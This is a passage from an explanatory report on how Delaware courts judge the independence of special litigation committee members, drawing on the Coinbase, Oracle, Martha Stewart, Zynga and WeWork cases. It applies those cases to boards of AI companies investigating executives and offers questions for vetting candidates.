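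Rajaram said the co-investments "didn't really matter" because they had not yet made a profit. But an investor still waiting for a return has reason to stay on good terms with the firm that led the round, because a company's prospects can depend on whether its lead investor keeps supporting it.

The committee also tried to treat Rajaram as separate from Firebolt. But he had testified that almost all his investments between 2018 and 2024 went through Firebolt, and he was actively involved in its decisions. McCormick found no factual basis for treating him and the fund as unconnected.

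The committee also argued that it was investigating Andreessen himself, so Rajaram's dealings with Andreessen Horowitz should not count. McCormick pointed out that the firm had made the trades and benefited from them, allegedly using Andreessen's confidential information. A board can avoid this mistake by listing everyone who gained from the conduct under investigation.

Rajaram swore that his dealings with the defendants occupied "no space in mind", and that he would sue them without hesitation if the investigation called for it. He said he did not care whether Andreessen Horowitz survived or disappeared. McCormick replied that a member's belief in his own independence does not decide the matter, even under oath, so she had to judge his relationships instead. *Chancery Denies SLC's Motion to Terminate Coinbase Derivative Suit Based on Material* (Cabin, Feldman and Herrold, 2026) advises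 companies that a committee can't defeat a challenge by relying on such testimony. Nearly every committee member would sincerely testify to being independent, so the testimony can't distinguish biased members from unbiased ones.

At the hearing, the committee's lawyer, Brad Sorrels, called the ties professional rather than close and personal. Bloomberg Government also reports that the committee argued that Rajaram had made about 700 investments and that nobody had shown any coordination with Andreessen Horowitz. Fifty out of 700 is about 7%, which does make the firm look like one contact among many. But a shareholder can show that one investor valued another's invitations without proving that the two coordinated.

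### Judging the ties together

McCormick did not identify any single tie that would have disqualified Rajaram. She relied on the cumulative effect of his ties, including Andreessen's presence at several milestones in Rajaram's career, the 50 or so co-investments and the emails containing referrals. She said Andreessen's status in Silicon Valley was not necessarily what raised doubt about Rajaram's independence. Cabin and colleagues conclude that a challenger doesn't need a "smoking gun".

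This approach is consistent with *Ayers*, where the directors' minor ties to Foley did not add up to a serious one. A few substantial ties, however, can reinforce each other. For example, Rajaram's early backer later sat on the board of the company that bought Rajaram's start-up, then invested in his fund, and the backer's firm became Rajaram's most useful source of deals.

A committee can be independent even if a member has had some contact with a person under investigation. In a 2023 case over the energy services company Baker Hughes, the committee's only member had exchanged "a handful of messages" with one of the people under investigation. The judge counted this as a flaw but had no doubt about the committee's independence, and ended the suit. The opinion is on the Delaware Courts website.

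Listing ties as separate entries on a disclosure form makes each one look smaller than it is. To test their combined effect, a board can write a short chronological account of the candidate's whole history with the subject and give it to someone who knows neither of them. An account of Rajaram's dealings with Andreessen would have fit on one page, and a reader would have quickly seen why a shareholder might object.

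### Why one member was enough

The committee lost even though Kramer's independence was not in dispute. A committee of two needs both votes to reach a conclusion, and a judge cannot tell what the report would have said without the member in doubt. Cabin and colleagues note that when a committee has more than two members, a shareholder has to raise a real dispute about the independence of a majority of them. A third member therefore gives some protection, though a compromised member can still influence the other two in private.

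Coinbase's board might well have done better to appoint Kramer alone, although the judge in the Baker Hughes case called a committee of one "not ideal". It could also have considered Tobias Lütke, a third director, who joined the board after the listing, or recruited someone new. It appointed Rajaram as well, and the court rejected the committee's motion almost two years after the committee was formed.

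Neither Grabski nor McCormick questioned Rajaram's good faith, and McCormick remarked that the committee's report might eventually prevail. A member who honestly tries to reach the right answer acts in good faith, but isn't independent if their position makes that unusually hard. A board can therefore turn down a candidate for a committee without accusing them of anything. It should say so, because directors who feel insulted by questions about their independence will be slower to disclose their ties.

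### Where AI companies' ties overlap

Most of Rajaram's ties came from ordinary start-up funding. An AI company can have other kinds of ties, because one firm may be its investor, supplier and customer at once. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. An AI company's directors may also run or own start-ups that depend on its models.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company is accused of hiding a failed safety test so that a funding round could close. Those who gained would include the chief executive, existing investors whose shares rose in value and any employees who sold shares in the round. A cloud supplier would also gain if it owns shares in the company and expects it to spend much of the new money on its services. A director who works for that supplier has a tie to the case even if she has never met the chief executive.

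Suppose another director runs a start-up that builds its product on the company's model. Stock-exchange rules would probably not disqualify that director. Strine (2016), in *Sandys v. Pincus*, sets out the Nasdaq rule, which automatically disqualifies an executive of a business that pays the company more than $200,000 or 5% of the company's gross revenue in a year, whichever is greater. If the AI company takes in $10 billion a year, the start-up could pay it up to $500 million without disqualifying the director under this rule. The rule compares the payment with the company's revenue, but a board choosing investigators needs to know how much the director depends on the service. The start-up might pay only $50,000 a year and still be unable to operate if the chief executive raised the price or cut off its access.

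A board should also check its candidates' co-investors. If the director's start-up raised money from the cloud supplier, she has a second reason to avoid a finding that would hurt the supplier's investment. Neither tie has to involve the chief executive personally, so a form that covers only dealings with him would miss both.

### When everyone in the industry has ties

AI companies may object that anyone who understands their business will have ties like these. Delaware judges have not always rejected this argument when it was made about Silicon Valley. In 2016 the Delaware Supreme Court considered a suit over Imperva, a data security company whose directors came mostly from venture capital firms that had repeatedly invested with one of its founders. Emeritz quotes Leo Strine, then the chief justice, telling the shareholder's lawyer that "business happens because of relationships" and that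 "Silicon Valley is big". Strine suggested that investors with large sums at stake had good reason to watch the founder closely and would stop backing him if he treated them badly. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

Nine months later Strine wrote the majority opinion in *Sandys*, about insider share sales at the games company Zynga, and reached the opposite conclusion. Two Zynga directors were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture firm that held 9.2% of Zynga and had also invested in a company co-founded by the wife of Zynga's founder. The defendants argued that the founder depended on the firm for money, not the reverse. Strine answered that venture firms compete for the best entrepreneurs, and that networks develop among "repeat players who cut each other into beneficial roles". He saw nothing wrong with that, but thought people in such a network might hesitate to sue one another.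 Zynga's own board had already classified the two directors as not independent under Nasdaq's rules, which made his decision easier.

Justice Karen Valihura dissented because the shareholder had given no facts about the size or profits of the investments or how much they mattered to the two directors. Her objection is reasonable in a demand-futility case, but not when a committee has the burden of proof.

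Kelly Kramer is the best counterexample to the claim that everyone is compromised. She had been chief financial officer of Cisco, one of Silicon Valley's largest companies, and before that of General Electric's healthcare systems business. She had sat on two other public company boards, and she chaired Coinbase's audit and compliance committee. Yet she had no earlier relationship with anyone on Coinbase's board or in its management. Grabski's lawyers had good reason to look for one, but they did not challenge her.

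Kramer knew the technology industry well, but she had made her career in the finance departments of large companies and did not depend on venture capitalists for her next opportunity. Boards that look for investigators among founders and start-up investors will keep finding people like Rajaram. They could look instead among finance chiefs, auditors, retired judges and executives from other industries.

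One director at one company doesn't show that there are enough such people. An insider-trading inquiry also suited Kramer's financial background better than a dispute over a model's safety would. People who can judge safety tests may well have worked for the company, its rivals or its investors. The board can leave them off the committee, which can hire a specialist to advise it instead. But McCormick noted that a committee's advisers must also be independent, so the board would need to check the specialist's ties too.

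## Checking friendships, shared institutions and gratitude

Social ties, meaning links through friendship, family, gratitude or membership of the same institution, can make a director a poor choice of investigator even when no money is involved. She may owe her career to the person under investigation, for example, or expect to keep meeting him socially for decades. Social ties are harder to check than structural ties, because people rarely write them down and judges have struggled to say how strong a tie must be to matter. The fullest judicial account comes from a case about two university professors whose jobs did not depend on what they decided.

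### The Stanford professors

In December 2000 the software company Oracle told investors to expect earnings of 12 cents a share for the quarter ending in February. In January, four of its directors sold shares at $30 or more. Larry Ellison, the chief executive and largest shareholder, sold 29 million shares for over $894 million. Jeffrey Henley, the chief financial officer, sold $32.3 million worth, and two outside directors, Donald Lucas and Michael Boskin, sold about $5 million worth each. On March 1 Oracle announced earnings of 10 cents a share, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging that the four had traded on inside information.

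Oracle's special litigation committee had two members, both Stanford professors. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired the computer science department, and Joseph Grundfest taught law and had served on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both had joined Oracle's board after the share sales. They charged $250 an hour, less than they could earn elsewhere, and offered to return the money if the court thought it compromised them. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report recommended dropping the claims.

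Strine (2003) refused to let a committee of two Stanford professors end the shareholder lawsuit in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. In its report, the committee had told the court little about the defendants' connections to Stanford. The shareholders' lawyers found much more when they obtained documents and questioned witnesses under oath.

| Defendant | What the committee disclosed | What the shareholders' lawyers found |
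|---|---|---|
| Michael Boskin | He was a Stanford professor | He had taught Grundfest in the 1970s, when Grundfest was a doctoral student. Both were senior fellows and steering committee members of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research |
| Donald Lucas | He had given money to Stanford, including $50,000 in shares to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. About half of that went to Grundfest's research | He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own, including $424,000 to the institute and about $149,000 to the law school. He chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million more. He also chaired the institute's advisory board, and its conference centre bore his name |
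| Larry Ellison | Nothing | His medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford, and Oracle had given over $300,000. He had discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme there, and had told a newspaper that he would leave Stanford his house, worth over $100 million |

The scholarship programme came closest to involving a committee member directly. The institute's director had drawn up the proposal and listed a course for Grundfest to teach, apparently without asking him. Strine believed Grundfest's testimony that he had not agreed to anything. By 2003 the talks had ended and Ellison had sworn that Stanford would not get the house, but he was still an obvious person for the university to ask for money.

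The committee argued that its members could not have been influenced by gifts they had not known about. Strine gave this little weight. He thought Oracle's board should have looked into the defendants' links to Stanford before appointing two Stanford professors, and the committee should have done so before reporting. He also found it hard to believe that Grundfest had not known of Lucas's gifts, since Grundfest belonged to an institute whose conference centre was named after Lucas. If a board leaves a candidate's social ties unexamined and the shareholder's lawyers find them first, the judge may doubt the committee's competence as well as its independence.

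### Why tenure was not enough

Nobody could punish either professor for recommending a lawsuit, since both had tenure and neither raised money for the university. The committee argued that this made them independent, because courts in many earlier cases had considered whether the accused dominated a director or could hurt him financially. Strine agreed that the professors would pass that test but thought it was the wrong one.

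He gave the example of two rich brothers on the same board, neither dependent on the other. If domination were the test, one brother could investigate the other, and he doubted that any sensible person would accept that.

In his account, people act out of love, friendship, collegiality and envy as well as for money. Company directors also tend to belong to institutions with strong expectations about how members treat each other. A professor who accuses a colleague of a crime keeps his post but may lose standing among people he meets at the faculty club. Courts should not assume, without evidence, that directors have "unusual social bravery".

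The committee's task made this worse. Refusing a colleague's request is easier than concluding that he has done something seriously wrong and should be sued. A small committee also bears the discomfort of that decision alone, while a full board shares it among more people. And the professors had to decide what the defendants knew and intended, which depended partly on whether they believed the defendants.

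Strine thought Grundfest would find it difficult to judge Boskin's conduct without thinking about their history. He thought this could make Grundfest go easy on Boskin or, just as well, be harder on him to avoid looking like a loyal former student. An investigator with a grudge against the subject, or with a reputation for toughness to protect, has the same problem.

This reasoning rests on a judge's sense of human nature, and Strine noted that neither side had cited any social science. He accepted that Grundfest might be a rare person who could put such things aside, but the committee had the burden of proof and had offered no evidence of it. The committee also warned that companies would struggle to recruit professors as directors. It had earlier argued that sharing an employer with Boskin meant little because Stanford had 1,700 professors. Strine replied that if Stanford alone had that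 many, other west coast universities must have many more without such ties.

In a footnote, he disclosed that he had spoken the year before at a Stanford programme for company directors that Grundfest ran. This tie was far weaker than those he was judging. A committee member could reasonably disclose ties this weak too.

### Fear of awkwardness

In the Oracle opinion, Strine doubted that anyone in Palo Alto, the town beside Stanford, could accuse Ellison of insider trading without some fear of social awkwardness. The decision did not require this remark, and applied as a rule it would disqualify everyone in the town from judging him.

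McCormick addressed the remark in her 2026 Coinbase ruling because Marc Andreessen has a similar standing in Silicon Valley. She thought it was a fair social observation but not a statement of law. Fear of social awkwardness does not by itself disqualify a committee member. Strine had similarly said that Ellison's prominence did not disqualify everyone who lived nearby. He accepted that the facts about Ellison might not have been enough on their own, and the ties to Boskin and Lucas decided the case.

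A board investigating a famous AI executive can therefore consider candidates who work in the same city or field. Awkwardness about investigating the executive matters more when it comes from an actual relationship, as a 2010 case about a family party illustrates.

### When friendship is enough

Most friendships do not disqualify a director. Veasey (2004) set out this rule in *Beam ex rel. Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, Inc. v. Stewart*, a suit over Martha Stewart's allegedly illegal sale of shares in the drug company ImClone. A shareholder, Monica Beam, argued that Stewart had damaged her own media company and that its board could not fairly decide whether to sue her. Stewart and the company's president clearly could not judge the matter, so Beam needed to disqualify only one more of the six directors.

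In *Beam v. Stewart*, a shareholder argued that three directors of Martha Stewart's company were too close to her to be independent. Darla Moore had attended a wedding reception where Stewart was also a guest, and *Fortune* had written about their close friendship. The company's president had called Arthur Martinez "an old friend" of hers and Stewart's. Naomi Seligman had contacted a publisher, at Stewart's request, about a critical biography of Stewart.

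The Delaware Supreme Court accepted all three as independent. A friendship as close as family ties, or closer, can disqualify a director, but a shareholder has to give specific facts supporting an inference that the director would rather risk her reputation than the relationship. Moving in the same circles and going to the same weddings did not support that inference, even though Stewart held 94% of the votes. The trial judge had called Moore's case "quite a close call", but the Supreme Court disagreed that it was close. It added that Beam might have found better evidence if she had first asked to inspect the company's records.

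In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court found a friendship close enough to call a director's independence into question. Shareholders of Sanchez Energy had challenged an alleged overpayment in a deal with a company linked to its chairman, A.R. Sanchez Jr. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Allegations of Both a Close Friendship* (2015), the dispute over independence concerned another director, Alan Jackson, who had been the chairman's close friend for more than half a century. Directors & Boards' *Legal Brief* adds that Jackson and his brother were executives at a company where the chairman was a director and the largest stockholder, and that Jackson had given $12,500 to the chairman's campaign for governor. Jackson's executive job was his main source of income.

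The trial judge had considered the friendship and the job separately and found neither sufficient, but the Supreme Court considered them together and reversed. *Delaware Court Refinement of Director Independence Analysis* (Deckelbaum, Hamill and colleagues, 2015) describes the business ties as consistent with the friendship. When a man's old friend also has influence over the company that employs him, the friendship is harder to dismiss as casual. The ruling does not establish that fifty years of friendship would be enough without the job. An earlier decision, which Veasey cited in the Martha Stewart case, had held that a lifelong friendship alone was not enough.

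A year later, in *Sandys v. Pincus*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that co-owning a private aeroplane was enough to disqualify another director, Ellen Siminoff of Zynga. She and her husband owned it with Zynga's founder, Mark Pincus. The court reasoned that few people share something so expensive, and that sharing it takes regular planning and cooperation. It inferred a close and continuing friendship, although the shareholder had offered little else about how well the two knew each other.

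### Gratitude and family

A director can also feel indebted to someone who is not a friend. In *Lewis v. Fuqua*, Hartnett (1985) rejected a committee whose only member was Terry Sanford, the president of Duke University and a former governor of North Carolina. Sanford was investigating J.B. Fuqua, the head of Fuqua Industries, who had allegedly led other insiders in buying shares that the company could have bought. Fuqua was a trustee of Duke, and he and his company had recently pledged it $10 million. The two men had many past political and financial dealings, and Sanford was himself a defendant in the suit. Hartnett thought the investigation was thorough, but wrote that a committee of one should, "like Caesar's wife, be above reproach".

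Sanford's job as a university president included looking after donors, which made his case easier to decide than that of the Stanford professors. But judges have not treated all university presidents alike. In the Oracle opinion, Strine compared two other decisions. One court doubted the independence of a president who had obtained a $25 million gift from the chief executive. Another accepted as independent a president whose university had received over $1 million from the chief executive and had educated the chief executive's son.

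Chandler (2010), in *London v. Tyrrell*, considered whether a director could feel indebted to a man he had once employed. Michael Tyrrell and other directors of iGov, a government contractor, had granted themselves share options at a price that two shareholders thought too low. Tyrrell later recruited two new directors, who became the special litigation committee. One of them, Vincent Salvatori, had employed Tyrrell in the 1990s and promoted him to chief financial officer. He testified that Tyrrell had been "very helpful" in getting him a good price when he sold that company in 1998. The two had barely been in touch since. Chandler saw a strong possibility that Salvatori felt obliged to Tyrrell, though he did not find that this was so. Because the committee had the burden of proof, that possibility was enough for him to rule against it on independence.

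The other member, John Vinter, was married to Tyrrell's cousin. The families were not close, but the Vinters went every year to a large party Tyrrell gave in honour of his late mother. Chandler could not rule out that Vinter had thought about arriving at the party after recommending a lawsuit against the host. This social awkwardness counted. It differs from the awkwardness of accusing a famous man in Palo Alto because Vinter had a particular family and event to worry about.

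Chandler had also dismissed the Martha Stewart suit as trial judge. The rulings differ largely because Beam had the burden of proof in the first case and iGov had it in the second.

Gratitude can also disqualify a director when the shareholder has the burden. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the leaders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The trial judge found that the shareholder had fallen one director short of showing that the board could not judge the matter. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because it doubted that W.J. Rankin, Blue Bell's retired finance chief, could be impartial. The Kruse family, which had long run the company, had hired him as an assistant and promoted him for decades. The family had also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after him.

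Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether the same person should be both chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court did not think this proved that he could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse. Disagreeing with someone about how to organise a board is much less personal than accusing him in court. Rankin had retired, so the family no longer controlled his salary, but he still owed them his career. When a candidate offers an old disagreement as proof of independence, a board should ask what she lost by disagreeing.

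### A working rule

Judges repeatedly consider how long the relationship has lasted, how intense it is, what the candidate owes the subject and what she would lose socially by finding against him, though they have no formula for deciding these cases.

The length of a relationship matters mainly as evidence that both people value it. A fifty-year friendship was strong evidence in the Sanchez case, but Salvatori had worked with Tyrrell for only about five years, and his gratitude for a successful sale mattered more than how long they had known each other. A relationship's intensity shows in things the two people do together that acquaintances normally do not. Buying an aeroplane together is stronger evidence than attending the same wedding reception, which most professionals do with people they hardly know.

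A candidate's debt to the subject is strongest when the subject gave her something she could not easily have got elsewhere, such as a career or a public honour. Unlike a fee, this debt may never lapse. Social loss can also arise between people who are not friends. Boskin and Grundfest did not socialise, but they belonged to the same institute and would keep meeting the same colleagues there. A board that asked only about friends would have missed this connection.

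A single strong tie can be enough to cast doubt on someone's independence, as with the aeroplane, and several weaker ones can add up, as they did for Gokul Rajaram, whose backer had been present through much of his career.

### Objections from both sides

Some lawyers think the line is too unpredictable. Directors & Boards describes judges as "understandably reluctant" to sort through social relationships when a director has no direct financial interest. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Special Litigation Committees in Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, describes the comparison with Caesar's wife as memorable but too vague to help a lawyer decide whom to appoint.

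The record partly supports them. Strine admitted in the Oracle opinion that Delaware judges had been inconsistent. They had disqualified a brother-in-law and a grandson but accepted a cousin, and he did not try to reconcile the results. He later wrote the Sanchez, Zynga and Blue Bell opinions as chief justice, so much of the modern law on social ties reflects one judge's view of how people behave.

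Others think that courts still miss most social influence. Charles Murdock, a law professor, treated the special litigation committee as a way to shield wrongdoing by directors (Murdock, in *Corporate Governance*). The broader criticism, known as structural bias, is that directors share a culture and a natural sympathy for each other, so even those with no special tie to the accused will tend to protect him. The Delaware Supreme Court has never accepted this as a reason to disqualify a director. In 1984 it said the difficulty was establishing the bias with specific facts, and in the Martha Stewart case it treated the alleged friendships as the ordinary kind that form on boards.

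Veasey answered the critics in that case by drawing on a 1989 article he had written with Michael Dooley. He argued that outside directors depend on their reputations, so it is implausible that they would risk their reputations and future income to avoid the embarrassment of calling a colleague to account, as the structural bias argument implies.

The argument works only if somebody is likely to discover the favouritism. When no court reviews an internal investigation, a director who asks gentle questions will usually suffer no harm to her reputation, but she will still have to face the chief executive if she asks hard ones.

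The need for specific facts also makes ties that leave a public trace easier to challenge. Beam knew about Moore's friendship with Stewart because a magazine had written about it. Shareholders can find out about a named building or a large donation, but not a weekly phone call. This should worry a board more than the unpredictable line, because a board can choose people who are well clear of the line but can't avoid a friendship it hasn't discovered.

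### Questions for any candidate

A board should ask a candidate for facts and let someone else judge them. These questions follow from the cases:

1. When did you meet the subject, and when did you last spend time together that was not for work?
2. Have you ever travelled together, stayed in each other's homes, or owned or rented anything together?
3. Is anyone in your family related to the subject, or friendly with his family? Which events do you both attend?
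4. Has he ever helped you get a job, an investor, a buyer, a publication or an honour? Have you ever thanked him for something important?
5. Which universities, charities, clubs or other institutions do you have in common? Has he given them money, or talked about doing so?
6. Who suggested you for this board, and who suggested you for this investigation?
7. Have you ever quarrelled with him, competed with him for a job or criticised him in public?
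8. If you concluded that he had lied, whom would you find it hardest to face afterwards?

The last question is the most useful because it can reveal a mutual friend or shared institution that the candidate hasn't thought of as a tie to the subject. The answer to the sixth would have been worrying at iGov and at Oracle, where Lucas, with Boskin's help, had been the main recruiter of both professors.

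Somebody other than the candidate should check the answers. When Vinter's questioners asked how Tyrrell had known to call him about joining the board, he first said that they would have to ask Tyrrell. He mentioned that Tyrrell was his wife's cousin only when they asked whether he had known who Tyrrell was. He may not have been hiding anything, since people often forget to list relationships they take for granted. In a day, an assistant could search donor lists, old press coverage and the websites of institutions that both people belong to. Much of what embarrassed Oracle's committee had appeared in newspapers or on Stanford's website.

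Some of these questions are intrusive. A board can make them easier to accept by letting any candidate withdraw without giving a reason and by keeping confidential the answers of those who withdraw.

### Questions for AI researchers

People who can judge an accusation about a model's safety often come from a small research community whose members have studied, worked and sometimes lived together. A standard disclosure form for company directors would miss many of these ties, so a board should ask potential investigators about them directly.

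**Shared houses.** Has the candidate lived with the subject, his partner or one of his close colleagues? Housemates usually choose each other and have to cooperate constantly, and the tie can matter long after someone moves out. When the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. A candidate for an investigation should disclose this kind of tie as openly.

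**Funders.** A board should ask who funds the candidate's research, who has funded it before, and where she has applications in progress. It should also ask whether the subject or his company funds, advises or has a seat on the board of any of these organisations. Strine found the Stanford professors a hard case because they had tenure. A researcher on a one-year grant doesn't have tenure, and if the subject can influence the grant's renewal, she has a financial tie to him as well as a social one.

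**Movements.** Does the candidate belong to a community with strong views about the subject or his company? One example is effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good and have funded much AI safety research. Membership alone is weak evidence of bias, and the candidate's position in the movement matters more. Somebody who attends a conference once a year can ignore what the other attendees think, but a person who runs the conference, or whose friends nearly all belong, would have much to lose from a conclusion that other members dislike. If members already consider the subject reckless, the pressure can also push the candidate to find against him.

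**Doctoral supervisors.** A board should check whether the subject supervised the candidate, the candidate supervised the subject, or both had the same supervisor. Boskin had taught Grundfest but was not his adviser, and the tie still counted against Grundfest's independence. A supervisor usually does far more for a student than a teacher does, by choosing projects, co-writing papers and writing references for years afterwards. A supervisor may also feel protective of a former student whose success reflects well on her. Thesis acknowledgements and lists of co-authors make these ties easy to check.

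The board should find out whether a candidate for investigator has worked with the subject at another company or university, and how large the team was. Two people among thousands of employees may never have met, while two of the first ten probably went through a great deal together. The board should also ask who hired and promoted the candidate, and why she left. Someone who resigned in protest at the subject's decisions may understand the accusation better than anyone else, but she would be better as a witness than as the investigator.

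A yes to one of these questions should not automatically exclude a candidate. Having the same supervisor ten years apart is a weak tie, and so is a single conference grant. But a researcher who once lived with the subject, worked on his first team and now depends on a funder the subject advises has several kinds of ties, all of which could bias the investigation in the subject's favor.

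## Choosing the members, the mandate and the lawyers

Outsiders can have good reason to doubt a committee even when its members have no ties to the people under investigation. The board may be able to overrule the committee, or the committee's lawyers may earn fees from someone it is investigating. The board settles most of these matters in the resolution that creates the committee, and the committee settles the rest when it hires its lawyers.

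### Who picks the members

Delaware law lets accused directors vote to create the committee that will investigate them, and often the board has no alternative. For example, defendants held more than half the seats on Coinbase's board when Adam Grabski sued.

Who chose the candidates matters more than who formally voted to appoint them. At Oracle and iGov, the shareholders' lawyers could show that the accused had recruited the people who would judge them. Directors with no stake in the matter should therefore find the candidates. If there are no such directors, the board can ask a search firm or a large outside shareholder for a shortlist, which the conflicted directors can then approve unchanged.

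The subject of the investigation may know something that the people choosing do not, such as an old quarrel with a candidate. He can tell them in writing, and they can decide whether it matters. He should not suggest names, interview candidates or hold a veto.

### One, two or three members

A one-member committee can succeed, as the Baker Hughes case shows, but judges examine it more closely. The member has no colleague on the committee to challenge her reading of the evidence or notice that she questioned a witness too gently. If a judge doubts her independence, there is also no other member whose judgment might support the report.

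A committee of two is no safer than a committee of one, because it loses its motion if either member lacks independence. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of an undiscovered tie serious enough to disqualify her. A committee of one then fails 10% of the time and a committee of two 19% of the time. A committee of three fails only if at least two members have such ties, which happens about 3% of the time. A committee of two can also deadlock.

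The arithmetic assumes that if one member has hidden ties, the others are no more likely to have them. That assumption is wrong if the same person recruited all three, or if all three invest in the same start-ups. A third member helps most when she comes from a different part of the business world than the other two.

### Sitting directors or new ones

Sitting directors know the company and can start at once, but they may have to investigate their own board. Kelly Kramer and Gokul Rajaram joined Coinbase's board in 2020 and were directors when it listed in 2021. Their committee had to examine why Coinbase chose a direct listing without a lock-up. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the committee reported that chief executive Brian Armstrong and the board had preferred a direct listing, while four officers had supported a modified version of an ordinary public offering. Armstrong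 made the final decision.

Kramer and Rajaram were therefore reviewing a choice that their own board had favoured. Chancellor McCormick did not treat this as a problem. It would be a much bigger problem if the chief executive were accused of misleading the board, because every director who heard him would be a witness. Directors who missed warning signs also have a reason to conclude that there were none.

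New directors have no such past to defend, but they may feel indebted to whoever gave them the seat. Delaware judges may still accept them, as the El Pollo Loco case shows, but a board that wants outsiders to believe the result should do more than satisfy a court. It can have people with no stake in the matter do the recruiting, set the new directors' pay in advance, and have them agree to leave the board when the work ends, since a director who hopes to be re-elected has a reason to please the people who control the election.

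One reasonable arrangement combines a sitting director who had no part in the events with two newcomers. The sitting director can explain how the company works, and the newcomers can outvote her if she is too protective of it.

### The powers the committee needs

If a committee can only make recommendations, the decision stays with colleagues of the person under investigation. The board resolution creating the committee should therefore give it exclusive and final authority over the matter, as Zapata's board did in 1979. When no one has sued, that authority has to cover discipline as well as litigation. The committee may need to suspend the chief executive while it works, or cut off his access to the systems that hold the evidence.

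The committee also needs money that the subject can't withhold. Coinbase's committee reviewed roughly 60,000 documents, collected from 31 people, and hired the investment bank Houlihan Lokey as its financial adviser. A finance chief who reports to the subject could slow work on that scale by questioning invoices.

Prosecutors look for interference of this kind in a company's compliance department, the staff who check that the company follows the law. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether the company has denied the department resources, and on what grounds. Prosecutors also ask what limits or delays access to data, and whether senior managers attend the department's meetings with directors. A board can put the same questions to its investigators halfway through the inquiry.

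Officers may resist giving a committee the documents it needs. Reed Smith (2020) describes a dispute at the office-rental company WeWork, where managers withheld company information from a board committee. Chancellor Andre Bouchard of the Court of Chancery ruled that officers could not decide on their own to keep the company's privileged material, meaning its confidential communications with lawyers, from the committee. A committee that has to go to court for its documents still loses months, so the resolution should order officers to hand them over. At an AI company, it should list test results, model logs and internal chat, since the engineers who control those records usually report, through their managers, to the chief executive.

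The committee should also set its own scope. A board that limits the inquiry to one transaction or one year may exclude the worst conduct before anyone has looked for it. The accused may complain that an open-ended inquiry turns into a search for anything embarrassing. The committee can address that concern by writing down its questions at the start and recording its reasons for adding any later.

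### The two WeWork committees

The larger WeWork dispute was about whether a board can replace a committee that has become inconvenient. The board of WeWork's parent, The We Company, set up a special committee to consider the company's options and negotiate a deal. Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee’s Motion* describes what followed. The committee agreed a rescue with the Japanese technology group SoftBank and its affiliates, which would provide $1.5 billion in equity and up to $5 billion in debt, and offer to buy up to $3 billion of shares from existing shareholders. SoftBank's side took control of the company and then ended the share offer, saying certain conditions had not been met. In 2020 the committee sued for breach of contract on the company's behalf.

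A month later, according to Reed Smith, SoftBank and the controlling shareholder asked the board to confirm that the committee had no authority to sue. The board appointed two temporary directors as a new committee to decide the question. The new committee concluded that the first one lacked the authority, and told management to ask the court to dismiss the case.

An earlier committee, with management's support, had sued the company's new controlling owner. Bouchard had to decide whether a temporary committee created in response could end that suit. No Delaware court had faced this situation before. The claim was not derivative, because the company itself had sued, but he thought the case was close enough to *Zapata* to apply a similar test. On December 14, 2020 he refused to dismiss the suit.

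The new committee failed the first step because Bouchard found flaws in its work, not because he found that its members lacked independence. The board had given the first committee "all rights and powers of the Board" in connection with a potential transaction, and he thought those words plainly covered a suit to enforce the resulting contract. The new committee had found the words ambiguous but apparently ignored other evidence of what the board meant, including statements by the lawyers who drafted them.

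He went on to the second step, although he did not need to, and found that dismissal would be "fundamentally unfair". One purpose of *Zapata* is to let companies get rid of meritless or harmful suits, and this claim was clearly viable. Dismissal would also have made it harder for the minority shareholders who had offered their shares for sale to recover anything.

Bouchard did not forbid boards from appointing a second committee. Two temporary directors who had considered all the evidence, and who faced a weaker claim or a vaguer resolution, might have succeeded. The first committee was also lucky that it had already filed its suit, because the company then needed a judge's permission to withdraw it. An internal investigation such as the one at OpenAI can end without a judge's approval, so a board that dislikes where it is heading may be able to close it quietly.

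The safest way to protect a committee is to write the protections into the resolution that creates it. A few words explicitly authorizing WeWork's committee to file and pursue lawsuits might have spared it the argument over its authority. The board can also promise not to dissolve the committee, replace its members or narrow its powers until it has reported. Since a board can usually repeal its own resolutions, it should publish the promise on the day it makes it, so that shareholders, employees and reporters will know if a later board breaks it.

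### Wilson Sonsini and Coinbase

Lawyers often run much of an investigation, and Delaware judges accept this as long as the members stay actively involved. But the advisers must meet the same standard of independence as the members. Grabski argued that Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that advised Coinbase's committee, did not meet that standard.

The committee had interviewed seven law firms before choosing Wilson Sonsini. The firm searched its records for conflicts and found no open work for any of the named defendants. It did have open work for businesses affiliated with four of them:

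| Defendant | Affiliated client | Wilson Sonsini's work |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | General fund advice |
| Surojit Chatterjee | A confidential start-up he founded | Legal advice |
| Kathryn Haun | A venture capital firm | Trademark advice |
| Fred Ehrsam | An affiliated firm | General commercial work |

Wilson Sonsini told the committee that it expected about $800,000 in fees from these clients and did not consider the work material. While the committee was investigating, the firm represented Andreessen Horowitz in at least ten financing rounds that raised over $700 million.

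The firm has a serious defence. It disclosed its ongoing work before the committee hired it, and the lawyers advising the committee were separate from those advising Andreessen Horowitz. Joseph Slights, a former Court of Chancery judge who had ruled against prominent Silicon Valley figures, led the committee's team. He testified that he would have had no qualms about recommending a suit against the defendants, and Grabski did not challenge his testimony or his independence. Grabski also argued that the firm was ideologically attached to Silicon Valley's investors, but McCormick dismissed this as conjecture.

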